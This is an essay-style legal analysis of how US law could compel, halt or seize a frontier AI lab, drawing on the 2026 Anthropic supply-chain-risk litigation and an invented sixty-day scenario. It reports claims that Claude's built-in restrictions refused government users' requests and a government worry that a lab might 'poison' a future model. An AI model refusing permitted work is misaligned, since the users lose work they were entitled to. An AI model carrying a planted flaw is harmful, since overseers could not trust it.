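*FAIR* gives more support to an order to supply an existing model than to an order to retrain one. The law schools in that case only had to give military recruiters the same access and help as other employers. A lab ordered to retrain a model would have to assign staff to write new instructions and reward answers they thought were wrong. Its strongest speech claim would be against having to do that work. If the Pentagon's contractors retrained a copy of the weights instead, the lab would have only a claim for money.

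### The supply-chain-risk designation

The government's campaign against Anthropic in 2026 gave courts a chance to rule on some of these arguments. After the company refused the Pentagon's ultimatum over military use of Claude, Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. on February 27 that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that, "effective immediately," no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

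Hegseth's ban on Pentagon contractors doing business with Anthropic could have halted the company. Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. They would have had to stop renting machines to Anthropic if they had obeyed the ban literally. The government later conceded that no statute let him impose it.

The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, rested on two statutes. Each let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts, but neither let it demand the model or stop the company's research.

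- Section 3252 of Title 10, from a defense law that Congress wrote in 2010, covers national security systems. The risk must be that "an adversary" will sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into or otherwise subvert them.
- Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more widely. The risk can come from "any person," and it includes manipulating a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its function.

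Congress requires challenges under the second statute to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file in two courts. On March 9 it sued in San Francisco over the first statute and the two social media posts, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the second statute. In both courts it claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded its legal authority.

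| Date in 2026 | San Francisco (section 3252 and the posts) | D.C. Circuit (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin issues a preliminary injunction | |
| April 8 | | Three judges refuse to pause the exclusion but speed up the case |
| May 19 | | The judges hear argument |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly every claim | |
| September 25 | | The court upholds the exclusion, 2–1 |
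| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

### The Pentagon's case for control

The Pentagon was concerned that a supplier might decide, in the middle of a war, what the military could do with its software. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call in real time for an exception to its two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon.

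The D.C. Circuit largely accepted this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended." He held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for favoring AI regulation, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

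Lin had considered much of the same evidence a month earlier and found almost no support in it for the government's case. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relied on unrebutted testimony that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The refusals that the government cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the military operation. By the time of the final ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in battle and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

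Lin also found the timing suspicious. Hegseth's department produced its four-page risk memo one business day after he announced the result. Michael wrote it, though department rules assign that assessment to the intelligence under secretary. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused section 3252. She rejected a claim based on the steel case because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked authority to tell agencies what software to use.

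The different wording of the two statutes explains some of the disagreement. Lin read section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks," and a supplier that openly states its limits is hard to describe as a saboteur. Section 4713 does not require an adversary, and a model trained to refuse certain tasks does, in a sense, deny its user a function. The judges in Washington were also reviewing the formal exclusion, while the angry posts were directly at issue in Lin's case. But the two courts also disagreed about whether there was any urgency and whether Anthropic's speech was the real reason, and those questions don't depend on a statutory definition.

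The government's argument is strongest as a reason to buy from another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and her March injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. The argument is a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, since the department could have written that restriction into particular contracts. It cannot justify Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is real, but Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

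As of early December, both designations are still in court. The last known ruling in San Francisco, by Lin, sets aside the section 3252 designation and blocks the wider bans. The government appealed her March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court to wait for the decision in Washington, where the section 4713 exclusion stands. In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected that it would, since the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

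### Why judges defer

Judges often defer to the government on national security because they lack access to intelligence, expertise and responsibility for the outcome. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that courts are traditionally reluctant to intrude on military and security decisions unless Congress provides otherwise. The Court also deferred when it upheld the 2024 law against TikTok, accepting the government's prediction of what China might do with Americans' data without requiring proof that China had already done it.

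Deference matters most at the start of a case, when a judge has to decide quickly whether an order stays in force. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict," the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. Even Henderson, who later dissented, was on the panel that issued that order. A president facing a takeoff lead might not have an argument as powerful as the war with Iran. But officials could say that a rival would soon have the same technology, and few judges would feel able to contradict them.

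Judicial deference has limits, and Lin quoted the Supreme Court's statement that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." Judges are readier to doubt officials who contradict themselves in public, as Hegseth did when he made two conflicting threats against Anthropic. They also tend to review the government's procedure more strictly than its assessment of the risk. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have heard from the Chinese sensor maker Hesai before listing it as a military company, but the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon went through the process again.

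### Orders that work before a ruling

Although Anthropic went to court quickly, it spent 27 days under the February bans before Lin blocked them. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The injunction prevented most of that loss, but it could not remove customers' worry that the government might try again.

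The Pentagon's exclusion lasted much longer. In early March its chief information officer ordered departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was lawful. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon had by then canceled its contracts with the company and begun removing Claude. If the full court eventually rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon may have moved its work to other models long before.

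A threat can also achieve its purpose without any ruling, because other suppliers see it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. CCIA, one of the groups that backed Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A lab that had read the ruling would think harder before refusing a demand for early access or looser limits.

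Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after filing its lawsuit, which is fast for a court. If the government halted a lab for that long during a takeoff, the lab would lose about six months of progress at the ordinary pace, but rivals working at that pace would gain only 17 days on it. An injunction would come in time to save most of a halted lab's lead, but too late to help a lab that had already handed over its weights.

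## A worked example: one lab, sixty days

A lab in a takeoff moves much faster than the courts, so the order in which officials use their powers matters a great deal. The following invented case shows how those powers would work in practice.

A San Francisco lab's models now do most of its research, which moves at ten times the usual pace. Its nearest rival would need eight months to catch up. The weights are stored in Virginia and Oregon, in data centers the lab rents from two cloud companies. Of the lab's 300 researchers, 100 are foreign nationals on work visas. A sovereign wealth fund from a friendly country owns 5 percent of the shares. One of the cloud companies notices what is happening and tells the White House. The lab refuses to stop the research or hand anything over.

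Day 1 is Monday, December 7, 2026, day 10 is December 16, and day 60 is February 4, 2027. The Defense Production Act expires on day 5 unless Congress renews it, and a new Congress begins around day 28. If nobody interfered, the lab's lead would grow from eight months to about 26 months by day 60.

### Day 1

Officials who want a halt would start with an "is informed" letter, because the commerce secretary can sign one without consulting other departments and it binds the lab as soon as it arrives. A careful letter would name the weights and source code of every model, including unreleased ones. A bolder letter would also cover foreign customers' use of the models. By evening the lab would have to lock 100 foreign researchers out of the code. Under the bolder letter it might also have to switch off its public models, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The lab could ask a federal judge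 for a temporary restraining order. It would have a decent chance of getting its customers back but a poor chance of restoring its foreign researchers' access to the code.

Meanwhile, the 200 other researchers and thousands of copies of the model continue training a successor, perhaps with extra machines that used to serve the public. The lab's lead may grow faster than before, at least until losing the people it locked out slows the work.

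Commerce could also send a subpoena under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, asking how fast the research is moving and what the unreleased models can do. The lab can contest the subpoena's scope in court, but deleting the logs after it arrives could be obstruction of justice.

Officials who want a handover have until Friday to use the Act's priority power. A Pentagon contracting officer can sign a rated order that afternoon. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, the order generally needs a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature certifying that it is authorized, and a statement that it serves national defense or emergency preparedness. The defense secretary must already have approved the program in writing, and the commerce secretary must withdraw the lab's right to refuse orders for things it makes only for itself. Suppose the order demands a full copy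 of the weights and training code by Thursday, day 4.

The normal deadline for answering an order is counted in working days and could fall after the Act expires. Contracts made before a lapse stay binding, but a lab that had not yet accepted the order would argue that it had no contract. Officials would therefore classify the order as emergency preparedness, which lets them demand an answer within hours.

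The lab refuses, its executives risk prosecution, and its lawyers go to court on Tuesday. A judge would probably pause the delivery for a week or two, because a later ruling could not undo the disclosure to government engineers. A judge would be less likely to suspend an order to run the model for the Pentagon ahead of other customers. The lab could keep training and selling its models under that order. Rated orders also pass down the supply chain, so the lab would have to place rated orders with its cloud companies for the Pentagon's work. It could then get machines for that work ahead of the cloud companies' other customers.

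Officials might instead send the order for the weights to the cloud companies. Those companies would have less reason to fight it, and the Act protects them from the lab's damages claims. But they do not own the weights and have never sold them, and the files would be useless if only the lab holds the encryption keys.

### Day 10

If the Act has lapsed, officials can no longer reassign the cloud companies' machines to a Pentagon project. Even with the Act in force, repurposing existing capacity could take weeks by jhallard's estimate, assuming the new user can get it running.

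The most complete halt still available is a blocking order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president declares an emergency over foreign theft of AI models, then orders a freeze on everything the lab owns, on the theory that the fund's 5 percent stake gives a foreigner an interest in all of it. Banks and cloud companies comply at once, and training stops. The lab can apply to the Treasury for a license and ask a judge for a restraining order. It would argue that a shareholder does not own a company's weights, that officials needed a warrant, and that fear of foreign theft does not justify stopping Americans from doing research. These arguments are strong, and a judge might well accept one within a week or two. Until then the lab can do little except plan experiments. A narrower order freezing only the fund's shares would probably survive in court, but it would not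 stop the research.

The freeze also comes late, after ten days at ten times the ordinary pace have added about three months to the lab's lead. If the freeze held until day 60, rivals working at the ordinary pace would win back less than two of those months, leaving the lab further ahead than it began. This would disappoint officials who wanted to close the gap, though those who feared the system itself would at least have stopped it for 50 days.

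To take possession by day 10, the government would have to prepare in the first week, because the Selective Service Act lets the president seize a facility only after the company has failed to fill an order. An agency would have to order the weights on physical drives by about day 2, with delivery due on day 9, at a price below $25 million to avoid the 60-day wait. When the lab misses the deadline, the president signs a second order, and federal officers enter its offices on day 10.

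The officers find the laptops, the internal papers and perhaps the servers that hold the code, but not the weights. Those are in Virginia and Oregon, in buildings owned by cloud companies that have not refused the government anything. The government could claim the lab's rights under its leases, and the cloud companies might agree. The lab's lawyers would ask for an injunction, arguing that weights are not "articles" and that nobody honestly values the best AI model in the world at under $25 million. A judge who had already blocked one delivery would probably see the seizure as a way around that ruling. The seizure stops the lab from using its offices, but it doesn't prevent the owners from suing or the staff from leaving.

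### Day 60

The steel companies got a final ruling 55 days after the seizure in 1952, but the 2025 tariffs stayed in force for almost nine months after a court first ruled against them. By February 4 the lab could expect an injunction against the weakest orders but perhaps no final decision.

The broad freeze has probably ended, but the freeze on the fund's shares and the export controls on the weights and source code probably remain in force. The president could sign a new sanctions order forbidding the lab to serve foreigners, which the lab would challenge under the exemption for information. The lab must keep its weights in the country and its foreign researchers away from the code, unless Commerce licenses them. It can lawfully train, use its models for research and sell to Americans. The two sides may already have made a deal, since the June shutdown ended that way after 18 days.

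If the judge kept the delivery on hold, the government has no copy of the weights, though it may have priority use of a model and many subpoenaed logs. If the judge let the delivery go ahead on day 4 and the lab kept working, the lab's newest model is about 18 months of ordinary progress ahead of the government's copy. Officials could keep up only by using the copy to do AI research, which would require the code, enough chips and people who understood both.

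The government still could not place a Selective Service Act order at a realistic price. Notice given on day 1 lapses when the old Congress ends, and a 60-day count starting in early January would not end until March.

### Which power affects which part of the lead

The table sets the main powers against the four parts of the lab's lead. Some entries depend on arguments that no court has settled.

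| Power | Weights | Code and methods | Computing power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order, Defense Production Act | Use of the model likely, a copy doubtful | Doubtful | Defense work goes first | None |
| Allocation, same Act | Weak | None | Strong against cloud companies if the machines go to defense work | None |
| Information demand, same Act | Perhaps testing on site | Strong for logs, recipes and papers | Reports on use | Sworn answers |
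| Export controls | Keep them from foreigners and foreign data centers | Same | Only data centers abroad | Shut out foreign nationals |
| Emergency economic powers | Freeze, if a court accepts the foreign interest | Same | Cut off rented machines, on the same condition | Stop wages |
| Secrecy order | None | Methods in a patent application | None | Forbid disclosure |
| Seizure, Selective Service Act | If weights are "articles" | Whatever is on the premises | Machines the lab owns | None |
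| Wire power in a threat of war, Communications Act | None | None | Cut the lines to data centers | None |

Several of these powers can keep researchers away from the work or restrict what they say about it, and one can make them answer questions, but none can make them do research.

### Compelling the researchers

The Defense Production Act's priority power does not cover employment contracts, and the Selective Service Act does not require a seized company's employees to stay. The Defense Production Act once had a title on settling labor disputes, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

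Congress could not easily fill the gap. The Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery in 1865, also forbids "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. GovInfo's *Constitution of the United States of America* (1992), the official commentary, quotes the Supreme Court calling the amendment "an absolute declaration." Annenberg Classroom's *13th Amendment* summarises the modern cases as banning work forced by physical restraint, injury or law. A statute that jailed engineers for resigning would force them to work by law.

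The Court has made exceptions for duties that people owe to the state. OnLabor's *When is forced labor consistent with the general basic system* traces them through *Butler v. Perry* (1916), which let Florida make men work on public roads, and the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), which upheld military conscription. The government could argue that research in a national emergency is a similar duty. But the Court justified compulsory road work by a custom it dated to Anglo-Saxon England, and compulsory research has no comparable history.

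Judges may order strikers back to work without violating the Thirteenth Amendment, according to Chan Robles' *Situations in Which the Amendment Is Inapplicable*, but an engineer who resigns alone is not on strike. Seizing a company also does not guarantee that its employees will work, even when they are organised. Truman seized the railroads in spring 1946, but the workers continued with their strike plans, according to the teaching site History Matters.

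Researchers at a frontier lab are also unusually free to leave. jhallard points out that California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and that a surprising number of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Higher pay would not keep many of them if they objected to the seizure. Foreign researchers on work visas have less freedom, because they generally have up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Officials might see that as leverage, but a researcher who left the country would take the know-how with them. Export rules may forbid that person to explain controlled technology to a foreign employer, but the rules would be very hard to enforce.

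### Know-how that a seizure cannot capture

Officials who seized the lab's records would learn which experiments worked, but much less about why they worked or what to try next. jhallard describes frontier research as work without a recipe, in which an experiment succeeds for reasons nobody understands and a few specialists know how to diagnose failures. The best evidence is Meta, which hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had still not rejoined the leading labs by early 2026. If money and talented people were not enough for Meta, a government with the lab's files but fewer talented people would probably struggle too.

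In the same essay's scenario of a coerced lab, nobody quits at first, but a model the government has ordered takes twice as long as usual to deliver. Three or four essential people then leave within a month, and their managers spend their time reorganizing. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. This is one former insider's thought experiment, and some researchers would surely stay out of patriotism or curiosity. But The Cairo Review argues that even in China, where the state has far more power over companies, a nationalized lab could lose its best people and fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power.

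In this hypothetical case, researchers who left on day 10 could join a rival lab before the end of the month. Trade secret law would bar them from using the lab's confidential methods but not from using their general skill and judgment, and that distinction is hard to enforce. A seizure intended to capture the lab's lead could therefore help rivals catch up.

### Whether automation makes staff unimportant

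Models already do most of the research in this lab, so a government that had the weights, the code and enough machines might not need many of the people. It could ask the model to explain the code. jhallard was describing labs in early 2026, where better models mainly made programmers more productive, an effect jhallard considered well short of a takeoff.

How much the staff matter depends on how much work is left for them. Suppose the models do nine-tenths of the research in almost no time, while people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Projects then finish ten times faster, and people's work takes up nearly all of that time. If the best people leave and their replacements take three times as long, the lab slows from ten times the ordinary pace to a little over three, losing about two-thirds of its speed even though the people who left did only a tenth of the work. Once the models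 can do the last tenth as well, losing the staff would hardly slow the research.

If the government seized the lab on day 10, it would probably still need the lab's researchers to continue the work, but by day 60 it might not. Officials could not tell from outside how close the lab was to running its research without them, which is a good reason to send the subpoena first. Even after that, the government might need the researchers for safety, because the people who trained an automated researcher are best placed to judge whether its results are sound and whether it is doing what its operators asked. Engineers could remove the refusals from a seized copy, but officials still would not know whether to trust the model with the rest of the research.

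### If the lab cooperates

A willing lab could stop training on day 1 without any order, and antitrust law would not bar it from acting alone. A joint pause with its rivals would take longer. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the required consultation and public notice take at least 17 days, and writing procedural rules could add a month. The agreement could be ready by day 60 but not by day 10. The president's part is quick. Trump's June finding for weapons makers took only a memorandum, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026).

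The voluntary 30-day review would limit what officials could do with the model. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes the order's conditions, which include confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on use. For broader access, the government would need a contract. Under it, the government could pay for a deposit of the weights and station officials in the building, and the researchers could explain their work. Commerce could exempt the lab's foreign staff from export controls on the first day, as it did for Anthropic's after two weeks.

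Only cooperation could deliver all four parts of the lead within days, because the staff might agree to come too. But the lab would weaken any later claim to compensation by volunteering its secrets.

### If Congress has declared war

A declared war would remove the main obstacles to a fast seizure order. Section 4882 of Title 10 has no price ceiling and no waiting period, so officials could order the model weights on day 1 at a realistic price and take possession as soon as the lab refused. The president could also cut the lines to the lab's data centers under the Communications Act. Judges would still have to decide whether a data center is a "plant" that can make military supplies, but few would want to stop the order in the meantime.

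War alone would not let the president draft the researchers, because the general power to draft people into the armed forces ended in 1973 and Congress would have to restore it. Congress can do so fairly quickly. In 1917 it declared war on Germany on April 6, and the draft became law on May 18, 42 days later. On that timetable, the first researchers would be in uniform only near the end of the 60 days. An ordinary age-based draft would also miss many of them, since only men aged 18 through 25 now register. The army could order drafted researchers to report to the lab, but it could not force them to do good research.

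### If Congress acts within days

Congress came close to drafting civilian workers in peacetime in May 1946. Railroad workers had gone on strike even though the government had seized the railroads, and on May 25 Truman asked Congress for power to draft "all workers who are on strike against their Government." During the speech, the secretary of the Senate handed him a message that the strike had just ended on terms he had proposed (Truman Library, 1946).

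The House passed the bill anyway, according to the National WWII Museum's *Wages and Working Conditions*. The Harrisburg Telegraph reported at the time that it passed quickly and seemed headed for delay in the Senate. An existing law made it a crime to encourage a strike at a facility the government had seized, which the newspaper called far milder than the bill. The Senate then removed the power to draft strikers and sent the rest back to the House, where it stalled in the Rules Committee, according to Papers Past's *Great Handicaps*, a press report from that June.

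One chamber can therefore pass a drastic measure almost at once, while the other may take long enough to reconsider it. If both agreed in the first week of the invented case, a short statute forbidding training above a set scale or transferring ownership of the weights could be in force by the time the government would otherwise have seized the lab's offices. The lab could sue for compensation and challenge any ban on publishing its research, but it would have little chance of stopping the transfer. Its researchers could still resign, since the Thirteenth Amendment limits Congress as well as the president.
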